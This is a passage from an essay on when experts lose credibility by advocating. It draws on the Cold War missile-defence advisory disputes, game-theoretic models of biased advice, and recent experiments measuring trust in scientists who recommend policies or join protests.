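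The case for the dissenters rests on how officials used private advice. Foster told a Senate committee that he had discussed Safeguard with PSAC before Nixon's decision. Garwin, in his own letter to the journal, wrote that Foster brought it to PSAC on 17 March, three days after the announcement. Sidney Drell, who served on another panel that reviewed the system, complained that Foster had credited the panel with recommendations it never made. Primack and von Hippel thought an adviser had to decide whether officials wanted his advice or only his name. If he left in protest, the government would lose his advice as well as his name.

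An adviser owes the president silence about what the president asked and what the committee answered. But there seems to be little reason for him to keep quiet about his own opinion of a radar if he can defend it from public facts, and even less once an official has misreported that opinion to Congress. So the dissenters seem to have been justified in speaking out, at least where they revealed no confidences. This did not protect PSAC, because a president can dismiss advisers who have done nothing improper.

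### The 1971 inquiry into expert testimony

A professional society also attacked critics of the ABM. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, was Safeguard's leading supporter outside government. He belonged to the Operations Research Society of America, whose field applies mathematics to military and business decisions. In November 1969 he asked the society to examine his opponents' professional conduct. It appointed a committee of six and published the committee's report in September 1971.

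Much of the report dealt with estimates of how many of America's roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had said about 25%, and Wohlstetter about 5%. The committee criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions, including his reading of a Pentagon chart. It also found that Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg had claimed official backing for calculations that had none. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971), the columnist Joseph Alsop quoted the committee's charge that they had failed to "distinguish properly between the roles of analyst and advocate".

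Some of the criticism was fair. Rathjens admitted that he had misdescribed one of Wohlstetter's assumptions. He, Wiesner and Weinberg had also turned down an invitation to take part. The journal's editor, Hugh Miser, argued that nobody had shown any of the committee's findings to be wrong.

Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, divided the dispute into whether the missiles needed defending, whether Safeguard could defend them, and whether having it was worth the political consequences. The opponents had argued mostly about the second question, and the committee looked almost entirely at the first, as Wohlstetter had suggested. It therefore missed a serious weakness in the case for Safeguard. If the Soviets had far fewer than 500 large missiles, enough Minutemen would survive without any defence, and if they had far more, the attack would overwhelm Safeguard. Doty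 thought the system could help only briefly, while the Soviet force grew through the narrow range in between.

He also thought the committee used two standards of proof. It let Wohlstetter assume that the Soviet Union could retarget missiles within seconds to replace any that failed, a technique neither country was known to have. But when Wolfgang Panofsky doubted that Soviet submarines could pin American missiles in their silos, the committee said that doubters must consider every reasonable tactic and show that none would work.

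The society's authority to judge the scientists was also disputed. Five of its thirteen officers and council members objected to its taking on a "quasi-judicial function", and none of the scientists it faulted were members. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from a group that had opposed the ABM, reported that one committee member had been a Pentagon official during the debate and had earlier lost a post under Rathjens. Alsop wrote that the member denied holding a grudge. The newsletter also printed a letter in which Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, congratulated the society and predicted that experts would be "considerably more careful" before Congress.

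Paul Gottfried defended the principle well in a letter in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*. He argued that expert witnesses rely on their professional reputations and that neither newspapers nor hearings have referees, so the witnesses' peers have to check their claims. But a check on one side's weakest arguments, at the request of its chief opponent, was unlikely to persuade anyone. Doty found that, among people who knew the subject well, every opponent of the ABM disliked the report and every supporter but one approved of it. The society also damaged its own standing. Philip Morse, its first president, threatened to leave, saying it would have become "a pressure group rather than a scientific society".

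### The physicists' study of 1987

President Reagan revived missile defence in March 1983 by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative. Physicists soon quarrelled with the administration about it, as some did about nuclear winter, and thousands of academic scientists pledged to refuse the initiative's research money. The American Physical Society, the physicists' main professional body, commissioned a study instead. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group, which included scientists from the weapons laboratories, and the government gave the group access to secret work.

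Their report, published in April 1987, assessed only whether directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) could meet the requirements of a missile defence. It left out cost, arms control and whether the country should want such a defence. It found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Even in the best circumstances, the report said, an informed decision about whether such weapons would work would require a decade or more of intensive research.

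The Pentagon office in charge of the programme called these conclusions unduly pessimistic, and some weapons scientists disputed the calculations. But the office had cooperated with the study and accepted it as an independent appraisal. The government did not respond by cutting off its critics, as it had with Oppenheimer and PSAC.

The earlier cases are evidence against the obvious explanation, which is the study's restraint. The 1949 committee had also set out its technical findings separately from its opinion, which it gave in secret at officials' request, and its chairman still lost his clearance. The American Physical Society also took a position on policy when its council issued a separate statement in April 1987 opposing any early commitment to deploy. But because the statement was separate from the study, a supporter of the programme could reject the council's opinion and still use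 the study's figures.

Having members from the weapons laboratories probably helped the group, because it made them hard to dismiss as hostile to defence work, even though Panofsky and York were among the reviewers. The group's independence may have mattered more, because Reagan could not abolish the American Physical Society as Nixon had abolished PSAC. But independence alone does not make a study persuasive, since the Operations Research Society was also a professional body.

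Timing also made the study easier to accept. In 1954 Strauss was acting during a national hunt for communists, and in 1969 one more vote could have stopped Safeguard. In April 1987 Congress was not close to voting on whether to build laser weapons, and the administration had turned to interceptor rockets, which the study did not cover, for any early deployment. Officials could therefore accept its findings without giving up anything they were about to build. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the authors' independence and the timing explain the lack of reprisals better than the study's form does.

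## Why listeners discount an adviser who wants a particular outcome

Strauss and Nixon got rid of advisers for political reasons. But a listener with no such motive can still reasonably give less weight to an expert who wants a particular outcome, even if he thinks she is honest and competent. Economists have worked out how large this discount should be and how it can also apply to impartial experts.

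### The discount as ordinary inference

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a chemical is dangerous, and an adviser then warns him that it is. How far he should change his mind depends on how often she would give that warning if the chemical were dangerous, and how often if it were harmless. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance of danger after a warning = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

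Here *h* is the chance of danger before the warning, *r* is the chance that she warns if the danger is real, and *f* is the chance that she warns if it is not.

Suppose a listener thinks a chemical has a 20% chance of being dangerous. An impartial adviser warns about 90% of dangerous chemicals and 10% of safe ones, so her warning raises that chance to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. An advocate warns about 95% of dangerous chemicals and 60% of safe ones, so her warning raises it only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48), or about 28%. The advocate misses fewer dangerous chemicals, but her warnings are weak evidence of danger because she also warns about most safe ones.

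The adviser may be honest. She may think that missing a dangerous chemical is much worse than banning a harmless one, and so speak up on thin evidence. That could be a sensible policy for her, as it is for a smoke alarm, but her listener should still allow for how little evidence she needs before she speaks up.

Usually he does not know which kind of adviser he is hearing. If he thinks she is equally likely to be either, her warning raises his estimate that the chemical is dangerous to about 40%. Across all chemicals, dangerous or harmless, an advocate warns 67% of the time and an impartial adviser 26%, so he now thinks it 72% likely (0.67 / 0.93) that she is an advocate. An impartial adviser's warning therefore counts for less than it should, and giving it makes her look partisan. Learning the truth about the chemical may not restore her reputation. If it proves dangerous, the chance that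 she is an advocate falls back to 51%, slightly above where it started, since both kinds of adviser usually warn of real dangers. If it proves harmless, the chance rises to 86%.

The discount applies almost entirely to warnings. The chance of danger drops to 2.7% when an impartial adviser gives no warning, and to 3.0% when an advocate gives none.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

The advocate in that example follows a fixed habit. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) instead examines what happens when an adviser chooses her words to get her way and the listener knows it. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk, meaning that the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot verify it.

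A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version. The legislator must choose how strict to make a rule, *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If he knew all the facts, he would choose strictness *t*. Only the adviser knows *t*, and the legislator considers every value equally likely. His loss is (*y* − *t*)², so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad. The adviser's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², where *b*, her bias, is how much stricter than his ideal she would always like the rule to be. Both of them know *b*.

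She cannot credibly tell him *t*, because if he took her word for it, she would report *t* + *b* and get exactly the rule she wanted. But she can still tell him something vaguer, such as "low" if *t* is below some cut-off *c* and "high" if it is above. He then sets the rule at the middle of the range she indicates, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". For her to have no reason to cheat, she must be indifferent between these two rules when *t* is exactly *c*. Her ideal rule at that point, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

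By the same reasoning, with more than two messages, each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *d*, their lengths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *d* must be greater than zero, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be below 1, and the largest whole number *N* that satisfies this is the maximum number of distinct messages the legislator can believe.

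For a bias of 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2. The value must be below 1, so the adviser can use at most three messages. For a bias of 0.2, two messages give 0.8 and three give 2.4, so she can use at most two. For a bias of 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, so nothing she says can inform the listener.

| Bias *b* | Messages he can believe | Ranges of *t* they mark out | Rules he chooses | Cut in his expected loss |
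|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0.50 | none |

*The last column compares his expected loss with what it would be if he had no adviser.*

At a bias of 0.2, a listener who hears "low" knows that *t* is in the bottom tenth of the scale, but one who hears "high" knows only that it is somewhere in the other nine-tenths. The adviser can be precise only when the facts favour a weaker rule than she would like.

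The adviser's bias also doesn't move the average rule in her favor, because the legislator corrects for it and the average stays at 0.5 whatever her bias is. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, shows that her expected loss equals his plus *b*², so she too would be better off if she could convey more information.

This qualifies Pielke's preference for open advocates over stealthy ones. Disclosure helps, because an adviser does not mislead a legislator who knows *b*, but it does not restore the lost information. An adviser who hides her bias can do better for herself, since a legislator who thinks she has none will give her *t* + *b* until he finds out.

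*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands. But the 0.25 cut-off applies to a single message that always arrives as sent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) showed that if messages sometimes get garbled, an adviser with a bias between 0.25 and 0.5 can convey something. The listener allows for the chance of an error and reacts less sharply to a "low" message, so the adviser is more willing to send one. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) found that a longer exchange of messages can improve on a single one for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35. In theory, a long conversation in an official's office might convey more than a single statement at a hearing would.

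### Building credibility and spending it

A listener who does not know an adviser's bias has to judge her by her record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled an adviser who might be a friend or an enemy, and who becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can also build credibility this way, because a good record makes a later lie more effective. At some point she gains more by lying than by keeping her good record.

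Suppose a listener thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that an enemy would tell the truth about half the time on minor questions. After one accurate report, he puts the chance that she is a friend at 67%, and after three, at 89%. If she then lies about a major question, he will probably believe her, but only that one time.

An honest expert may need her credibility on the same occasion that a dishonest one would choose to exploit it. When a scientist who has been right about many small things asks for trust on one very large thing, she may be sincere, but a patient deceiver would build up the same record before making the same request. Her record therefore helps, but less than she might expect.

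Experts who warn of something that has never happened, as AI safety researchers do, can build a track record only on smaller and nearer predictions, such as what the next generation of AI systems will be able to do. Listeners then have to decide how much accuracy on those predictions should make them trust the larger warning.

### Why an impartial adviser may hold back

Sobel assumed that a friend tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped that assumption and found that a friend sometimes won't. The friend in his model is an impartial adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants, both now and in later decisions. Her evidence is right more often than not, but she cannot prove what it is, and the listener suspects that she may be biased in a particular direction. After he acts, he learns the truth and revises his opinion of her before asking about something else.

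Morris's example is a social scientist advising a policymaker. She is not a racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy, which a racist would also oppose. If she gives her real opinion, the policymaker will think her more likely to be a racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgement so that people listen to her later, even if she is neither vain nor worried about her career.

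In the chemical example, suppose danger and safety are equally likely, the adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and the listener gives even odds that she is impartial. In the model, a biased adviser always warns if the present and later decisions matter equally to her. An impartial adviser who reports honestly warns in 75% of cases where the danger is real and 25% of cases where it is not. So even after a warning that proves correct, the listener lowers the chance that she is impartial from 50% to 43% (0.75 / 1.75). After a false alarm, he lowers it to 20%. If she reports no danger, he becomes certain that she is impartial and remains certain even if she turns out to be wrong.

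Oppenheimer was in a similar position. He advised against the hydrogen bomb, as a Soviet sympathiser would also have done, so the advice counted against him whatever its merits. On Morris's reasoning, it would not have cleared him of suspicion even if it was right.

Morris proved that when later decisions matter much more than the present one, the listener learns nothing from the adviser. The impartial adviser is so eager to look impartial that her reassurances no longer depend on her evidence, so he ignores them. But Morris also pointed out that this total loss is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. An adviser who thinks the present decision matters more than everything she will be asked later should say what she believes and accept the damage to her reputation. Much of the disagreement among experts about speaking out may be about whether the important decision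 is the present one or a later one.

If listeners are already nearly sure that an adviser is impartial, one unwelcome report does little damage to her reputation. On this account, it was reasonable for the young climate scientists who spoke to Messling and colleagues to say they would establish a reputation before advocating. The public hears less from them in the meantime, however.

Suspicion also has benefits. A biased adviser who wants to keep her influence may tone down her advice, and listeners can learn whom to trust by watching what advisers recommend. Morris found that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss from impartial advisers who hold back.

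He also noted that his biased adviser could want just what the listener wants but have been certain of the answer before she saw any evidence. The listener has the same reason to discount her advice, even if she is sincere. This is awkward for any field that people join because they already fear the thing it studies, as many AI safety researchers presumably did.

### A reputation held in common

An adviser who wants a particular outcome risks her field's reputation as well as her own. Most listeners cannot tell one epidemiologist from another, and they judge a warning partly by what they think of epidemiology.

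The even odds in the first example could describe a field in which half the members are advocates. If the listener thinks only a tenth of them are, a warning from someone he doesn't know raises the chance of danger to 60%, compared with 69% in a field with no advocates. If he thinks nine-tenths are, the warning raises it only to 30%. An impartial researcher has the same evidence in each case, but how far her warning moves him depends on how many of her colleagues he thinks are advocates. If the impartial members also hold back, as Morris's adviser does, the researchers the public hears from will be more partisan than the field as a whole.

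Individual incentives make this loss of trust hard to prevent. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each gains 1 unit from speaking out, perhaps in attention or influence. Each one who speaks also lowers trust in the field a little, which takes 0.03 units from every member, herself included. Whatever the others do, she is better off by 0.97 units if she speaks. So all 100 speak, and each gains 1 unit but loses 3, ending up 2 units worse off than if nobody had spoken. A researcher who stays quiet while the other 99 speak does even worse, losing 2.97 units.

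Nobody in this example is reckless or dishonest. Each speaker bears only a hundredth of the damage she does, so appealing to her self-interest will not restrain her. A rule that binds everyone would restrain her, but a field has no obvious way to enforce one.

The figures are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. The damage may not grow evenly with the number of members who speak out, since the first few might do most of it. The example also leaves out any public benefit from speaking out, which could easily be worth more than the field's reputation. Experiments can test whether one scientist's advocacy lowers trust in her colleagues at all, an effect called field spillover.

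### Evidence, concessions and imperfect listeners

All these models concern claims that the listener must take on trust. In a separate set of models, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two kinds of model as opposite ends of a range. When the listener can check the evidence, the adviser's bias matters much less. An adviser with strong evidence shows it, so a listener who sees none infers that the adviser's evidence is weak. An adviser with fairly strong evidence then does better to show hers too. The same reasoning applies to each weaker level of evidence, until the listener takes silence to mean that the evidence is as weak as it could be. Morris likewise found that his result fails if the adviser can prove afterwards what she saw.

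The physicists' 1987 claims about beam weapons were much easier to check than a claim that the Soviet Union would keep a treaty, because scientists in the weapons laboratories could redo the calculations. But few legislators can check a calculation themselves, so they ask another expert and then have to judge that expert's motives. This reduces the problem of trust but doesn't remove it. Listeners also can't tell when an adviser is leaving out evidence unless they know what evidence exists.

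The models imply that an adviser is more believable when she speaks against her known bias, since in all of them listeners discount what they would expect her to say. Wolitzky notes that an adviser who always wants a stricter rule ought to be believable when she admits that the facts call for the weakest one. A company researcher who says that her employer's product is dangerous should be more believable for the same reason, unless listeners suspect that the company would profit from regulation, as critics of AI companies have alleged. Small concessions prove less, because the enemy in Sobel's model would make those too.

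Listeners can also compare advisers. In some models Wolitzky describes, a decision-maker can learn the whole truth from two biased advisers by believing them when they agree and doing something both would hate when they disagree. No senator could have used this method with the missile defence witnesses.

The least realistic assumption may be that listeners apply Bayes' rule. Real people might not notice an adviser's bias, or might notice it and ignore her entirely when Bayes' rule would move them from 20% to 28%. Some theorists have added credulous listeners to the cheap-talk model. Blume and colleagues cite work in which the presence of such listeners can allow an adviser to reveal everything she knows, in exaggerated language that more sophisticated listeners discount. People may also judge the adviser by whether they like her conclusion, as both sides of the missile defence dispute seem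 to have done with the Operations Research Society's inquiry. This is not necessarily irrational, since someone with good reasons for a firm opinion should doubt a source that contradicts it. But it means the same advocacy can greatly reduce an expert's credibility with one audience without affecting it with another.

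## What experiments show about scientists who advocate

Researchers have tested how people respond to scientists who advocate by writing several versions of a statement or profile that differ in how far the scientist's advocacy goes, then comparing the ratings each version gets. In most of these experiments, recommending a policy did little or no harm to a scientist's credibility. In a recent one, people trusted a scientist noticeably less after reading that she had been arrested at a protest, and trusted other scientists in her field slightly less too.

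### Recommending a policy

In the best-known experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia invented a scientist called Dr Dave Wilson. In the summer of 2014 they showed American adults (1,235 of them, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*) a short biography of him and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Each person saw one of six posts, which the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), describes:

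- a recent scientific finding;
- the risks and impacts of climate change;
- the pros and cons of different policies;
- a general call for action;
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal power plants;
- a call to build more nuclear power plants.

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos's *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. Participants' opinion of the scientific community as a whole hardly changed, whichever post they had read.

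Participants did see more personal politics and more intent to persuade in some of the stronger statements, according to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, but they mostly didn't hold this against Wilson. The advocacy was mild, though. One of the experimenters wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. They also never saw the interview in which Wilson supposedly argued for the policy.

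The experiment could also have missed a small loss. Only about 200 people read each post, and with groups that small, chance can easily produce or hide a difference of up to a fifth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average.

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested whether it matters which policy a scientist advocates. In autumn 2015 they gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version on each topic only described the dangers, a second added a mild proposal, and a third added a contentious one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law to put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the contentious one was a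 law requiring all Americans to get a flu shot every year.

Of the eight proposals, only the flu-shot law lowered Wilson's credibility, which fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The contentious proposal on severe weather, to restrict building on the coast, raised his credibility by 0.26 points. The mild proposals on severe weather and climate change raised it by slightly more, and the other four made no clear difference. The loss is more certain than the gains, since one modest gain in eight comparisons could easily be luck.

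Controversy alone doesn't explain this pattern. Readers rated the flu-shot law 3.64 out of 5 for controversy and the contentious climate proposal 3.51, yet advocating the climate proposal didn't reduce Wilson's credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that the flu-shot law felt more personal, because it would apply to everyone's body, while few people own land on the coast. Readers of the flu-shot article were also less likely to think that Wilson wanted to serve the public, and more likely to think that his political views motivated him.

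All eight proposals made readers think Wilson was trying harder to persuade them. But readers who thought this found him more credible on two of the topics and no less credible on the others. This is only a correlation, so people who already believed him may also have credited him with better motives.

These results fit Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a listener discounts an adviser only to the extent that their aims differ. Nearly everyone wants fewer people to die in storms, so a scientist who calls for better storm alerts reveals no conflict with readers. Calling for mandatory vaccination, however, may well show readers that the scientist's aims differ from their own.

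Trust also depends on what people expect scientists to do. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to believe that climate scientists usually aim to inform, and others that they usually aim to persuade. A persuasive message increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among those who expected information.

Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) also found a gain in credibility in a study in the Netherlands, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. They showed 996 adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version a professor explained the benefits, and in the advocacy version he also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Advocacy made him slightly more credible, mainly because readers thought him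 more sensitive and caring. Some of the gain may have come from his following his own advice. The advocacy did not make readers more willing to change their gardens. It also divided them a little, since those who worried least about climate change rated the advocate lower than the neutral professor.

Scientists who follow Pielke's advice to advocate openly may lose some credibility. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which acknowledging values seemed to make a scientist less credible, though the effect depended on whether the audience shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusions went against them.

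### Joining a protest

Friedman (2024) tested the effects of civil disobedience with a made-up newspaper article about climate change weakening the world's winds. Readers thought the danger was more serious if the scientist in the article had been arrested at a protest than if she had only urged people to act, and they did not find her less credible. But the readers were college students, mostly left-leaning and sympathetic to environmental action, so they were unlikely to object to her protest.

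*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) used a larger and more varied sample of 2,856 Americans. In October 2024, each participant read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In one version, only ordinary citizens protested. In another, an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest without joining it, and in a third he took part.

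Readers trusted Fraser about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it, and possibly a little more. The evidence that joining made no difference is weak. Dablander and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found that "no difference" predicted readers' trust in Fraser only 1.85 times as well as "some difference" did. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the ratio was 38, which is very strong evidence of no difference.

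Fraser's involvement also didn't reduce support for offshore drilling or increase support for the activists. It didn't lead people to promise environmental groups more of a $100 bonus that ten participants would receive.

Fraser supported the protest in every version that mentioned him, so the experiment cannot show what he lost by getting involved rather than only doing his research. If endorsing the protest had already damaged his credibility, joining it might have done no further harm. The question about environmental scientists in general is more informative, because people who read only about ordinary citizens answered it too.

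### Activists compared with scientists who stay out

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, reported in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, in which each participant saw two profiles of environmental scientists, one of an activist and one of a non-activist, in random order.

The first experiment, in July 2024, had 491 American participants. It compared an activist scientist, who went to rallies, wrote to politicians and belonged to environmental groups, with a scientist who wrote for the general public and gave interviews. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, by 0.10 standard deviations, but agreed with both scientists' comments about equally.

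For the second experiment, in September 2025, Thürmer and colleagues recruited 636 Americans and registered their predictions beforehand. The activist organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas to a port. The other scientist taught, organised a lecture series and answered questions from students and colleagues. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 and the other scientist's at 8.15, a gap of 0.54 standard deviations. There was also field spillover onto colleagues who had not protested. Participants' trust in scientists working on the same subject was 5.13 out of 7 after they read about the activist and 5.52 after they read about the other scientist, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations.

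If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.15 means the activist's average rating would be higher than about 44% of the ratings people gave the other scientist, compared with 50% if there were no gap. With a gap of 0.25 the figure would be 40%, and with a gap of 0.54 only 29%. So the loss from rallies is hard to notice and the loss from civil disobedience is substantial, although most people still found the arrested scientist's work fairly believable.

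The size of the loss depended on the audience. On the ten-point scale, people who did not consider themselves activists rated the arrested scientist's findings 1.8 points lower than the teacher's, while self-described activists rated them 0.8 points lower. The activists showed no significant loss of trust in the field. Losses were also larger among people who were further to the right, trusted science less or did less for the environment, the people a climate campaigner most needs to win over.

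But the profiles differed in more than activism. In the first experiment, the activist said that she saw no strong divide between her research and her activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". In the second, the teacher gave "evidence-based information" to anyone who asked, while the activist urged people to take "drastic action". Participants may have been reacting partly to these descriptions. An activist who kept her campaigning separate from her research, or who also taught, might have lost less.

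### Why the results differ

Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and concluded that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the kind of advocacy and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* summarises the review as finding no consistent evidence that advocacy either strengthens or undermines credibility. Several of the reviewers had run studies in this field, including two who worked on the Fraser experiment. Their conclusion seems right, but differences in study design explain much of the disagreement among the results.

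| Experiment | Comparison | Scientist's credibility | Trust in other scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Six posts, from a finding to a specific policy | Slight loss for nuclear power only | No clear change |
| Beall and colleagues | A policy proposal or only the dangers | −0.27 for the flu-shot law; +0.18 to +0.20 for three proposals; no clear change for four | Not measured |
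| van Sebille and colleagues | An advocating text or a neutral one | Small gain | Not measured |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joining a protest or endorsing it | Probably no change | No change, even compared with an article naming no scientist |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | Rallies or public communication | −0.15 (competence) | Not measured |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Arrest at a protest or teaching | −0.54 | −0.25 |

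*Numbers are in standard deviations. Those for Beall and colleagues are converted from points on their scale.*

Some of these results do not really conflict. Kotcher's experiment could have missed a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, like the one from attending rallies, because groups of 200 are too small to detect it reliably. Fraser's finding of steady credibility is also compatible with the arrested scientist's loss, because Fraser compared two supporters of a protest, while the arrested scientist, a protester, was compared with a teacher.

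Thürmer and colleagues make the same point about Friedman's students. The students rated the arrested scientist's credibility at 6.11 out of 10, close to the 6.71 in Thürmer and colleagues' sample. They argue that Friedman found no loss of credibility because he never asked about a scientist who took no part in activism. But their introduction says he compared the activist with a scientist who was just teaching, and Dablander and colleagues also mention a teaching condition. If he did make that comparison, his students' politics better explain why he found no loss.

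The results on field spillover are harder to reconcile. Dablander and colleagues had more than 900 people for each level of involvement by Fraser, enough to easily detect a loss of 0.25 standard deviations, and they found none. They also found strong evidence that the form of the protest did not affect this result. So neither their sample size nor the use of civil disobedience can explain the disagreement.

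One likely reason is that the scientist was more prominent in Thürmer and colleagues' profiles, which covered only the scientist. Fraser appeared in a news story about a protest, and only 29% of the people who read about him mentioned a scientist when describing the story. The questions also differed. Dablander and colleagues asked about environmental scientists in general, while Thürmer and colleagues asked whether specialists in the activist's own subject were open and unbiased.

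The comparison with a teacher may also have exaggerated the spillover. If reading about a conscientious lecturer raised people's trust in her field, part of the 0.25 difference came from that gain rather than from a loss caused by the activist. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it didn't include a group who rated the field without reading about any scientist.

Seeing two scientists could also matter, because people may judge an activist more harshly after seeing a colleague who stays out of politics. Thürmer and colleagues report no significant interaction between the type of scientist and "completion time", which apparently means whether people rated a profile first or second. If so, this contrast was probably not the main cause. Showing everyone two profiles also makes an experiment more sensitive, because it compares ratings from the same person.

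### What people say they want from scientists

Surveys about scientists' proper role come closer to measuring legitimacy than credibility ratings do. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) surveyed 71,922 people. In most of the countries, a majority agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. Thürmer and colleagues report that 54% of the survey's respondents supported advocacy and 20% opposed it.

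Americans are more divided. In the Pew survey of October 2024, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. In the 68-country survey, Americans who trusted science were much more likely to want scientists involved. In other countries this link was weaker or reversed, so American results may not apply elsewhere.

The wording of the question probably matters a good deal. Cologna and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 900 people and found that 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Support was lower in Pew's survey, at 51% overall, perhaps because Pew offered staying out of policy debates as the alternative. Cologna's respondents thought a scientist who advocated was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy.

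In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything. Many Americans were already suspicious of climate scientists by then. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew report in which only 23% of adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Someone who already thinks climate scientists have an agenda learns little from a post that reveals one, which may be another reason mild advocacy does so little damage.

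### The case for speaking out and the case against

These experiments give good support to scientists who want to recommend a policy in an article or interview. The teams of Kotcher, Beall and van Sebille tested twelve recommendations in total, and only two clearly lowered the scientist's credibility. A few seem to have raised it. Most people in most countries say they want scientists to be more involved in policy, and in the largest experiment even joining a protest did not change trust in environmental scientists generally. Scientists who keep quiet may also miss a chance to influence policy. A co-author of Cologna's survey, writing in Scientific American, gives the example of the scientists who supported banning the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and helped win support for the treaty that phased them out.

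However, the two recommendations that reduced credibility were ones that many people resist. A scientist risks more by taking a position on nuclear power or compulsory vaccination, where an expert's support might matter, than by calling for a law on hand-washing signs, which hardly needs her support. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on Kotcher's study, welcomed its findings but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light" to say or do anything without thinking of the consequences.

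The experiments also found little benefit from advocacy. Fraser's protest did not change readers' views on drilling, and the Dutch professor's advice did not make readers more inclined to plant their gardens. In Thürmer's second experiment, participants were 0.23 standard deviations less inclined to save energy or buy sustainable products after reading about the arrested scientist than after reading about the teacher. Only Friedman's students responded to civil disobedience as its supporters hope, by worrying more.

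Protesters can fairly answer that they are not mainly trying to persuade the people who read about them. A blockade may work by attracting press coverage, recruiting new members or putting pressure on a government, and none of these experiments measured those effects. Even so, the case for ordinary advocacy is much stronger than the case for getting arrested. A scientist can recommend most policies with little measurable loss of credibility, but one who blocks a railway has to count on those unmeasured benefits, and any loss of credibility may extend to her colleagues.

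### Invented scientists and real officials

The scientists in these experiments were fictional, and participants knew nothing about them beyond a few paragraphs. Real advocates have reputations and opponents. Beall and colleagues point out that nobody in their experiment saw a reply to Dr Wilson. A lobbyist who wanted to discredit a real Dr Wilson could spend years quoting his call for compulsory flu shots, including to people who had never read the article. None of the fictional scientists supported a party or candidate, either. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that an endorsement can reduce trust among the other side's supporters.

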